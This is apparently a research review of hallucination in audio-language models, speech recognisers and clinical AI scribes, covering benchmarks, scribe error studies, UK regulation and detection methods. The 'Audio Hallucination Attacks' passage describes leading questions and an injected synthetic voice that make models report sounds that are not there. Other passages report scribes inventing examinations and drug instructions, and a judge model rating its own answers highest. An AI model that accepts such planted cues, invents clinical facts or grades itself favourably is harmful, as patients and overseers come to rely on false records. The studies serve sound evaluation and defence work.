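MISHAP-Bench uses 3,000 clips from six public collections, divided equally among music, everyday sounds and speech. An audio-language model wrote four questions about each clip, 12,000 in total. Half are context questions about what the recording contains, and half are knowledge questions about related facts that the recording cannot supply. All are open questions, and each uses one of seven strategies to elicit an unsupported answer from the model being tested.

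| Category | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Contradicted premise | Asking how many drum-kit hits are audible when the tapping comes from a guitarist's fingers |
| Context | Absent premise | Asking how often a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell |
| Context | False negation | Claiming that a speaker never names William when the speaker does |
| Knowledge | Niche specifics | Asking for the exact date of the atomic strike after Hiroshima |
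| Knowledge | Unknowable provenance | Asking who recorded some breaking glass, and with which microphone |
| Knowledge | False authority | Citing the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", which does not exist |
| Knowledge | False premise | Describing Alberta as a US state |

The model can always avoid hallucinating by correcting the premise, saying that it cannot tell, or giving the right date in the case of the atomic strike.

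An LLM judge labels each answer as grounded or hallucinated. It receives the question, the answer, a written description of the clip and a rubric for that question, and it can search the web up to three times to check a knowledge answer. Seven graduate researchers labelled 1,000 answers for comparison. The judge agreed with the human labels 90.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.797), about four percentage points below the rate at which the humans agreed with each other. But the team had used the same 1,000 answers to revise the rubrics and the judge's instructions, so agreement on new answers could be lower.

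The judge has no access to the audio. If a description leaves out a dog faintly audible in the background, the judge could label a model's correct mention of the dog a hallucination.

The judge's instructions for knowledge questions are lenient in some respects. They allow a guess about who made a recording if the model labels it as a guess, and they do not penalise a model for mishearing the clip. They also allow a model to state a wrong fact while rejecting a false premise, so a model that correctly places Alberta in Canada but names the wrong capital would pass.

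### Results for ten models

The hallucination rate is the number of answers labelled as hallucinated divided by all answers, including abstentions.

| Model | Context questions | Knowledge questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.2% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.6% | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 55.5% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 57.7% | 43.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.9% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
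| Covo-Audio | 73.1% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.2% | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 65.2% | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 73.1% | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| MiMo-Audio | 78.5% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

The 36.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is an average of very different results. On context questions, it hallucinated in 73.6% of its answers about music and 62.6% of those about everyday sounds, but only 9.5% of those about speech. Its rate on knowledge questions about speech was twice as high, at 19.9%. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern for speech, inventing facts about the subject more often than they misreported the recording. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence against a false premise, whereas it has to interpret the sound of an instrument. But recognising the words does not help it determine whether a related claim is true.

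Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model from 2025, has almost the same overall hallucination rate as Gemini 3.7 Flash but hallucinates on different kinds of questions. It hallucinated on only 1.4% of the questions about unknowable provenance, against 34.2% for Gemini, but on 54.6% of those with a false premise about the world, against 25.8%. It also abstained on roughly three-quarters of the knowledge questions about everyday sounds and speech. Counting abstentions in the total, it hallucinated on 15.2% of the sound questions and 18.1% of the speech questions. If none of the abstentions counted as hallucinations, it hallucinated in well over half of the answers it attempted.

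The team also tried four ways to reduce hallucination without retraining. The most successful, audio-aware decoding, compares the model's scores for each possible next token with the scores it would give if it had no audio:

$$\tilde{z}_t = 2z_t - z_t^{-}$$

Here *z_t* is a token's score with the audio and *z_t*⁻ is its score without it. In the question about the cat in the doorbell recording, suppose "two" scores 3.0 both with and without the audio, while "none" scores 2.5 with it and 1.0 without it. The adjusted scores are 3.0 for "two" and 4.0 for "none", so the model now answers "none", which the recording supports.

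This method lowered the overall rate for all eight models the team could test it on. Kimi-Audio's rate fell from 50.5% to 32.8%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's barely changed. Qwen2.5-Omni's context hallucinations about speech fell from 37.2% to 25.2%, while those about everyday sounds rose from 50.6% to 64.4%.

### Closed questions about audio

*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the more usual approach. Its 5,720 questions come from templates, and most have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether one word comes before another or whether a recording contains a given sound. Most of the others have equally short answers, such as a count or which of two sounds is louder.

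Zhao and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that the audio does not support, and they distinguish it from a lack of ability. But their main score is accuracy, which cannot separate hallucination from lack of ability. A model that miscounts drum strokes is marked wrong whether it misheard them or answered without using the recording. They also count needless refusals as a kind of hallucination.

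Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, correctly judged whether two speakers' voices overlapped only 9.8% of the time. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, guessing would have scored about 50%. Zhao and colleagues report that the model refused to answer in most of the speech tasks, so its low score probably reflects refusals more than made-up answers.

Soi and colleagues had people re-label 1,000 answers to HalluAudio questions and 1,000 from AHa-Bench, an earlier set made up mainly of yes-or-no questions. On both, the original scoring gave much higher hallucination rates than the human annotators did, because it counted expressions of uncertainty, corrected premises and incomplete answers as hallucinations. This supports one half of their objection, that such scoring counts answers as hallucinations when they aren't. The scoring must also have missed any correct answers with invented details,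 but not often enough to cancel out the false alarms. Closed questions tend to produce short answers, which leave little room for invented details.

The two benchmarks also rank models differently. In HalluAudio, MiMo-Audio had the highest accuracy on speech (52.8%) and music (75.8%) and the second highest on everyday sounds, but in MISHAP-Bench it had the highest hallucination rate of all ten models. Evidently, a model can be good at telling which of two sounds came first and still accept whatever assumptions a question contains.

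### Asking about sounds that are not there

In *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (March 2026), Seth, Kumar and colleagues measured how much the wording of a question matters. They played Gemini 3 Pro a recording of ocean waves with no seagulls. The model correctly said no when asked whether seagulls were audible, but it described them when asked how far away they seemed to be.

The researchers repeated this with many recordings and two kinds of absent sound. Some were plausible in the scene, such as a dog barking outdoors, and others were random, such as beeping in a nature recording. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the absent sound as real. An LLM judged whether each answer did so, and it agreed with people on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

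| Model | Random sound, asked directly | Random sound, presumed | Plausible sound, asked directly | Plausible sound, presumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% | 60% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24% | 69% | 28% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 23% | 76% | 21% | 86% |
| R1-AQA | 72% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24% | 84% | 64% | 91% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2% | 87% | 16% | 89% |

Audio Flamingo 3 almost never answered yes when asked directly whether a random sound was present, so it had enough information to reject the sound. When the question was worded as if the sound were present, the model usually accepted that premise.

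A false cue can also come from the recording itself, just as a spoken instruction can divert an LLM-based recogniser. Seth and colleagues added a synthetic voice that mentioned a sound absent from the original recording, for example by claiming to have heard a dog. They then asked the models to describe everything audible. Gemini 3 Pro accepted plausible absent sounds 39% of the time.

Qwen2.5-Omni accepted 69% of the random sounds that questions presumed were in the audio, and 83% when told to think step by step. Retraining it on examples of good and bad answers lowered the rate to 39%, but the retrained model did slightly worse when asked directly about plausible sounds.

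The 36.5% from MISHAP-Bench is a rate for trick questions, because every question in that benchmark contains a trap. We can infer little from it about ordinary questions. If 2% of someone's questions assumed a sound that wasn't there, and the model accepted that assumption in 60% of them, it would hallucinate for this reason in 1.2% of its answers. Measuring the rate for the other 98% would require a separate test.

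People also ask misleading questions by accident. Someone who misremembers a meeting might ask a model why the treasurer resigned, when the recording contains no resignation. That person most needs a correction, but this evidence suggests that models often won't give one.

### One error from each stage of a medical scribe

According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a typical scribing product records the conversation, converts it to a transcript and generates a summary, which it may turn into a letter or enter in the patient's record.

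Suppose that a doctor and a patient are speaking by telephone about ramipril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause a cough.

| Stage at fault | What the speaker said | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Patient: "I stopped the ramipril last week because of the cough." | "I started the ramipril last week because of the cough." | "Started ramipril last week for a cough." |
| Writing | Doctor: "I'd like to listen to your chest, so please come in tomorrow." | The same words | "Chest clear on examination." |

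In the first row, the recogniser misheard one word and the LLM wrote a reasonable summary of the wrong sentence. An evaluator who checked the note against the transcript would find it supported. In the second row, the transcript is perfect, but the LLM invented an examination that could not have been done by telephone. The misheard word is the only error counted in the word error rate, which is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, across the two sentences. An evaluator would have to compare the note with the recording to catch both errors.

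Transcript quality is also a poor guide to note quality. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) rated transcripts and notes separately for six products. Two products had a "good" transcript and an "excellent" note, while another had an "excellent" transcript and a "good" note. All six products left out some information.

Omissions are harder to judge in a note than in a transcript. *For the record* (2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that writing a clinical record means deciding what is relevant and what is safe to leave out. A good note leaves out most of the conversation, so two doctors can disagree about whether a missing detail is an error.

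### Counting inventions, omissions and wrong details

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They counted hallucinations (made-up information nobody had discussed) separately from accidental inclusions (information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person). In one accidental inclusion, the draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The doctors also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could cause if nobody corrected it.

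| Error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious (22% versus 11%). Serious errors included a false diagnosis of diabetes and an instruction to take aspirin that was not part of the doctor's plan.

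The 11.5% may be slightly low, because the results combine errors rated 0 with drafts that had no errors. One example of an error rated 0 is advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave. The doctors also judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, not against a recording.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used a stricter procedure. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Some consultations were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. An LLM listed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important. Two LLMs from different companies then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12.

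At least one verified error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the three products recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations, like the clear chest in the example above. In one, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the scribe still wrote an examination section describing the rash. The scribes also invented patients' identities and dates, which the patient's record would often have supplied in a clinic. Excluding these errors, the rate was 24.8%.

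Half of the notes came from a scribe that received a transcript instead of audio. Any errors in those notes must have come from the writing stage, so the study probably understates how many errors a complete system would make.

Fox and colleagues then showed how much their own rate depended on the instructions to the reviewing LLM. When they reviewed a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient standard for accepting an error, the same model accepted 79.0% of the possible errors instead of 9.3%. The share of these notes judged to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%. The strict standard also rejects real errors. The doctor on the team examined nine rejected findings and judged all nine to be genuine.

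The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% from Davis. As a share of all errors, though, omissions were 23% in their study, about 45% at Davis (calculated from the table above) and 54% to 86% in four other studies they summarise. The studies may differ less in how often scribes leave things out than in what else they count as errors.

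They also summarise a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by LLMs and found hallucinations in 1.47%. This rate is per sentence, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of one note in three. If the errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

Inventions and wrong details can also outnumber omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 details, the scribe recorded 36 wrongly and left out 10. The errors included eight wrong drug names and a prawn allergy recorded as "nil known". The camera may have reduced omissions by capturing information that nobody read aloud.

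### Compared with notes that people write

Doctors make mistakes in notes too, so an AI scribe's error rate alone does not show that the scribe makes records worse. Palm and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits, according to Fox and colleagues. Palm and colleagues work for a company that sells AI scribes, and they used a single yes-or-no rating.

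A larger comparison came from the US Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five standard primary care visits. Fox and colleagues report that 30 raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The human notes did better in both comparisons, but clinicians who know that researchers will grade their notes may take more care than they would at the end of a long day.

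### Warnings from patients and the regulator's position

Some patients in England have found errors in their own records. Healthwatch England, the country's statutory patient watchdog, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults and collected 44 accounts from members of the public for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026). One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, spotted a misdiagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Healthwatch England warns that such errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't notice them. It also says nobody yet knows whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. The accounts came from people who chose to respond, so they can't show how common such errors are.

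The warning reached the national press at the end of August. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage, but the scribe dropped "null". Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The article's statement that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact is fair for the dropped "null", but the Prozac instruction fits the definition of a hallucination exactly.

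The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, had published its position on 29 July in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). The MHRA considers a scribe a medical device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, but not if the maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, or to draft a letter, for a clinician to review. The maker's marketing can determine the classification. In one of the guidance's examples, two scribes work identically, but only one is a device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

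The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known hazard and expects makers to reduce it through design before relying on warnings. But it says that unintended outputs do not in themselves change a product's intended purpose, so a scribe intended to summarise does not become a medical device because it hallucinates a diagnosis.

This appears to be a looser position than before. According to *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare*, law firm Burges Salmon's commentary on earlier guidance, the MHRA previously treated software as a device if its summaries went into patients' records. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that software is in effect supporting clinical decisions when its summaries inform a diagnosis or treatment. The objection has force, because a doctor who reads "chest clear on examination" may act on it whatever the scribe's maker intended.

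Scribes outside the device rules still have to meet the NHS's own safety standards. NHS England tells organisations to audit the notes regularly and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. But the main safeguard is the clinician. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check each note before adding it to the record, and makes them responsible for its accuracy.

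At Davis, doctors made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 drafts that had editing data. They may have read those drafts and found nothing to correct, so the figure does not show that they skipped the check.

### Whether anyone keeps the audio

A clinician can check a note from memory soon after the visit, but anyone who questions it months later needs the recording, which is often gone by then. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, for staff who manage patient information, says that organisations could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has confirmed that the summary is accurate. Deletion protects privacy, and HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) adds that it avoids duplicate records.

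American organisations set their own limits on how long they keep recordings and transcripts. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, while Microsoft keeps files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90. Patients can usually see the finished note but not the audio or the transcript.

Without the recording, a patient who finds an unfamiliar drug in their notes can dispute the signed document only from memory. An investigator also cannot tell whether the recogniser misheard a word or the LLM invented a sentence, and the two faults need different fixes. If the transcript survives, the investigator can find sentences the LLM invented, but a misheard phrase such as "started the ramipril" will look correct. Keeping a small random sample of recordings for longer, with patients' consent,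 would let hospitals measure both kinds of error while deleting most of the audio.

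## How well can software pick out the invented passages?

A hallucination rate does not show which passages are invented. Someone who relies on transcripts or AI summaries at work needs a detector, software that flags suspicious outputs for a person to check. Researchers test a detector by running it on outputs that people have labelled and comparing its flags with the labels.

### Scoring a detector

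The table shows how well GPT-4o mini detected hallucinations in the test portion of *HALAS*, where human annotators marked any words in Whisper large-v3's transcripts that matched nothing in the audio. The counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Hallucinated, according to people | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-4o mini | 72 | 167 |
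| Not flagged | 43 | 463 |

Precision is the share of flagged segments that really are hallucinated, here 72 of 239, or 30%. Recall is the share of hallucinated segments that the detector flags, 72 of 115, or 63%. F1 is their harmonic mean, as in the LongWiki test:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.301 \times 0.626}{0.301 + 0.626} \approx 0.41$$

Accuracy, the share of all segments labelled correctly, is a poor guide when most segments are clean. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 72%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored 85%. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 27%, a useful minimum for judging the results below.

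Many detectors score each output and flag those above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of clean outputs flagged, at every threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

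ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, but precision does. In *Careless Whisper*, a single run produced hallucinations in about 1.2% of segments. If GPT-4o mini had the same recall and false-alarm rate on such recordings, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

### What detectors work from

Some detectors compare the output with a reference, using metrics such as word error rate or similarity in meaning. These are useful for testing a recogniser but not for everyday transcription, where there is no correct transcript to compare against. LLM judges often need a reference too, but they are more practical for summaries because the user normally has the source document.

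Other detectors need no reference. Some estimate a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its own words, or from how much its answers vary when it receives the same question several times. Others use a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The classifier usually adds little computing time, but it requires access to those numbers, which most commercial services don't offer.

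### Results on real speech

Individual text metrics had only moderate success on *HALAS*. The best two, character error rate and a semantic measure called SeMaScore, each reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.81 across the seven recognisers. Perplexity, which Frieske and Shi had used to check fluency, reached at most 0.62, because many of the hallucinations are short and read like correct text. A classifier that combined seven metrics reached 0.83 and did about as well on a recogniser whose transcripts it had not seen in training.

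Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, studied the Whisper large-v3 transcripts in more detail. The table combines their results with those from *HALAS*.

| Detector | F1 with the reference transcript | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with a list of stock phrases and ten examples | 58.7% | 32.8% |
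| Classifier on text metrics | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Whisper's own confidence values | – | 23.6% |
| Whisper's decoder, one layer | – | 53.1% |
| Whisper's decoder, three layers | – | 56.1% |
| Whisper's decoder, whole output sequence | – | 62.1% |
| Text metrics and decoder signals combined | 68.3% | – |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same F1 score, but GPT-4o mini raised many false alarms, while Gemini missed 64% of the hallucinations. Gemini's 84.5% accuracy was no better than that of a program that flagged nothing.

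Simple classifiers did better than both LLMs, even though the LLMs had the reference transcript. The classifiers used only the internal values of Whisper's decoder when it wrote its end marker. Jasiński and colleagues improved on these classifiers by giving a small neural network the values from every step of the transcript.

This network and the text metrics performed about equally well on the same test portion of the data, with F1 scores of 62.1% and 62.8%. The paper concludes that the network is better, based on an F1 of 65.5%. But that figure matches the network's cross-validation result, for which the researchers repeatedly trained it on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The network is still more useful because it works without a reference.

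Whisper's own confidence values did worse at identifying invented text than flagging everything. Aparin and colleagues add that, on audio without speech, Whisper often produces a low no-speech score and high confidence, so invented text can pass both parts of the built-in filter.

The combined detector has the highest F1, with a precision of 71% and a recall of 66%, but it needs a reference. If 1.2% of segments contained hallucinations and the detector's false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about one in seven of its flags would be correct. This estimate may be too low, since *HALAS* consists of difficult segments and clearer speech might cause fewer false alarms.

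The detectors found longer hallucinations much more often than short ones. The text classifier, the LLM and the decoder network all caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mostly invented phrases of several words. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single words such as "was" or "the". An extra "the" is seldom harmful, so F1 may understate how well these detectors catch serious hallucinations.

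### Why the LLM judge had looked better

Atwany and colleagues had concluded that GPT-4o mini's labels aligned closely with human judgement, based on 60% agreement with a human annotator. The same model's F1 of 41% on *HALAS* looks much worse.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different statistics. Agreement includes outputs that both the judge and the annotator consider free of hallucination, whereas F1 excludes them. GPT-4o mini agreed with the *HALAS* annotators on 72% of segments, which is higher than 60%. This comparison is also imperfect because Atwany and colleagues used three labels and *HALAS* used two.

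The examples also differed. Atwany and colleagues checked only outputs with very high word error rates, many of which were clearly unrelated to the reference. In the *HALAS* test portion, only about 15% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts contained hallucinations, and some of these were a single invented word in an otherwise good transcript.

The definitions also conflict. Atwany and colleagues prompt an LLM to judge whether the meaning changed, but the *HALAS* annotators judged whether the words sounded like anything in the recording. An LLM that follows the prompt may flag a mishearing that changes the meaning, which *HALAS* counts as a false alarm, and ignore an invented "yeah", which counts as a miss. An LLM that receives only text also has to guess how the words sounded.

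The LLM judge's instructions seem to matter about as much as the model. Jasiński and colleagues raised F1 from about 42% to 49% by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Adding Whisper's known stock phrases to the prompt raised it to 56%, and adding ten examples from *HALAS* raised it to 59%.

### Where the model's attention goes

In April 2026, Waldendorf and colleagues tested a detector based on attention, the weights that determine how much each step of the output draws on each part of the input. When a model transcribes correctly, some of these weights move steadily forward through the recording. In a hallucinated example from Voxtral-3B, an audio-language model, those weights went back to the start of the recording.

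The team's best single measure is the share of attention that goes to the audio rather than to the words already written:

$$\text{audio ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{audio}}}{A_{\text{audio}} + A_{\text{written}}}$$

Three other measures track how much the attention changes between steps and how widely it spreads over the audio and the text. Waldendorf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these measures, using 40,000 recordings of European Parliament speeches in four languages. They compared the classifiers with uncertainty estimates based on the models' token probabilities.

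| Model and recordings | Hallucination rate | Best F1, uncertainty | Best F1, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, parliament | 1.1% to 5.7%, by language | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Voxtral-3B, parliament | 1.1% to 6.3%, by language | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2-Audio, telephone | 20.6% | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Voxtral-3B, telephone | 15.8% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Attention worked better on the parliamentary speeches, which resembled the training data. On telephone conversations, the best classifier for Qwen2-Audio flagged 67% of the transcripts, more than three times the share that actually contained hallucinations. It still tended to give hallucinated transcripts higher scores than clean ones, so a higher threshold would help, but choosing one would require labelled telephone calls. Uncertainty estimates did better on telephone speech than on parliamentary speech, probably because a model's output is more uncertain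 when the words are hard to recognise.

The classifiers performed poorly on another task, speech translation. They flagged 84% to 90% of the translations, although only 5% were labeled as hallucinations. Classifiers trained on translations did better, but their F1 was at most 0.37.

Automatic rules produced all of these labels. The rule for transcripts misses many hallucinations, so some of the apparent false alarms could be real hallucinations.

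### Uncertainty and the confident error

For written answers, the simplest uncertainty estimate is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to its whole answer:

$$U = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. Because it is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, longer answers tend to get higher scores.

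Semantic entropy measures disagreement between repeated answers instead. The software samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

$$U_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C_m)\log P(C_m)$$

where *P(C_m)* is the share of the probability that falls on group *m*. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. If those answers were equally probable, the semantic entropy would be log 3, or about 1.1. If the model had given the same wrong date three times, it would be 0, exactly as for a correct answer. Semantic entropy can't catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

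In a study first released in May 2026, Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty estimators on RAGTruth and three tasks from *HalluLens*, using three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For short questions about Wikipedia, most estimators' scores were moderately or strongly related to hallucination. On RAGTruth, where responses should rely only on the supplied documents, most performed close to chance.

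For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, counting the tokens in a response predicted hallucination better than any estimator did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.69 for the best estimator. Longer responses have more chances to include a hallucination, and the hallucination rate rose from 27% for the shortest fifth of this model's responses to 85% for the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, counting tokens was barely better than guessing.

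An estimator that did well on one task often did poorly on another. For the same model, the estimators' rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13. Some simpler methods were competitive, including the log probability above, which requires no repeated sampling. The models date from 2023, so the exact scores may not apply to current models.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a similar divide in six open models. Semantic entropy helped detect errors about facts the model should have learned, but it generally failed when the model's answer conflicted with a supplied passage or the passage didn't contain the answer. This is probably because a model that ignores or misreads a passage often does so in the same way each time. Measuring attention to the input worked better for these errors, for much the same reason that the audio ratio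 works for speech. A model that writes without drawing on its source may be relying on what it expects instead.

### LLM judges on written text

LLM judges are most reliable when they compare a short answer with a known correct one. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini and a panel of five doctoral students labeled 99 of 100 trivia answers the same way. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports 90% to 93% agreement between GPT-5.6 Sol and human graders on a harder test of knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored all four models 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the humans did, and the largest gap was for its own answers.

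Checking a longer response against a document is harder. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 on 2,675 RAGTruth responses and compared it with decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of hallucinated responses a judge catches and the share of clean responses it passes.

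| | GPT-6 Sol | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Hallucinated responses missed | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Clean responses flagged | 28.8% | 3.2% |
| Precision (calculated) | 64% | 92% |
| Cost of checking all responses | $10.97 | $0.09 |

Although the two judges have the same balanced accuracy, GPT-6 Sol would be better for screening medical summaries that a person will check anyway, and Perplexity Decider would be better if each flag triggered an expensive investigation. When the strongest decision model's lowest-confidence cases were sent to another decision model, balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, still at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost.

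Harvey LAB-AA also uses GPT-6 Sol to check legal documents for hallucinations. The model tends to flag clean RAGTruth responses, which suggests that the sceptical second pass in Harvey LAB-AA is necessary.

GPT-6 Sol's confidence as a judge was little help in finding its mistakes. Across five kinds of error, including false facts and self-contradictions, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes.

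Some apparent mistakes by LLM judges are mistakes in the human labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two older collections. The models matched the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two people then reviewed cases of disagreement. Where both models had rejected the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one collection and 55 of 63 from the other.

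These figures are probably biased towards the models. Two of the researchers did the reviewing, and they could see each model's explanation and the exact words it had flagged, but no comparable explanation for the original label. A fairer review would have hidden which label came from a model.

### False claims read aloud

A faithful transcript will still contain a falsehood if the speaker said something false. In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can detect such falsehoods in English, Russian and Kazakh. They collected news articles from Kazakhstan and had LLMs rewrite them with invented details, contradictions or misleading changes of context. Synthetic voices read the 12,013 originals and rewrites aloud, and speech recognisers transcribed the recordings.

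The detectors had to label each article as original or altered without seeing the source article or any other evidence. The table gives the results for two language models trained for the task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for altered articles and the F1 for originals.

| Language | Word error rate | mDeBERTa, original text | mDeBERTa, transcript | RemBERT, original text | RemBERT, transcript |
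|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Russian | 9.1% | 84.1% | 82.7% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Kazakh | 34.0% | 89.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

For both models, the loss grew with the word error rate, but this was not true of two others. One of them, XLM-R large, lost the most in English, which had the fewest transcription errors, so something other than transcription must have caused much of its loss.

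Surprisingly, mDeBERTa lost only about two points in Kazakh, where roughly a third of the words were wrong. Names are particularly prone to transcription errors, so a detector that depended on exact names should have lost more. This suggests that mDeBERTa relied partly on the general style of the text.

In the data used by Aristombayeva and colleagues, people had written all the original articles and LLMs had written all the altered ones, so a detector could score well just by recognising machine-written text. The team found direct evidence of this when they had an LLM rewrite true Russian articles without changing any facts. RemBERT flagged 35% of the true articles in their original form and 100% of the rewrites. For mDeBERTa, the share rose from 22% to 59%.

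The detectors were not responding only to style, since they also flagged 96% to 100% of the false Russian stories from a fact-checking organisation, which the team treated as human-written. But these stories came from different sources than the true articles, so the detectors may have picked up on other differences.

The team gave five audio-language models the same task without training them for it. Only Gemma-3n beat a program that always picks the more common label, with a macro-F1 of 58% to 63% on transcripts, compared with about 41% for the program. The team could not fairly compare these results with results from the audio itself, because most recordings were longer than a minute and at least one model's audio component cuts off after 30 seconds. A native speaker checked 120 Kazakh recordings and found major differences in meaning from the written article in 38% of them, so the synthetic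 voice had sometimes changed the claim that a detector was meant to judge.

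## What do current benchmarks miss?

A benchmark scores a system by comparing its output with an answer key. An error in the key lowers the score of a system that answers correctly and raises the score of one that makes the same error.

VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of European Parliament recordings, contains many errors in its reference transcripts. In one clip the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the 16-word reference begins "Mr President". A recogniser that correctly includes "Thank you" is counted as inserting two words and gets a word error rate (WER) of 12.5%, while one that omits them gets 0%.

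### Recognisers that copy the mistakes

Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, measured how often recognisers reproduce errors in reference transcripts. The team, from the voice AI company Hume AI, ran four recognisers on VoxPopuli's English test clips and flagged every place where all four agreed on a correction to the reference. They flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips, or about 40% of the clips but only about 3% of the words. In the transcripts that human annotators had already corrected, 93% of the flags matched a human correction.

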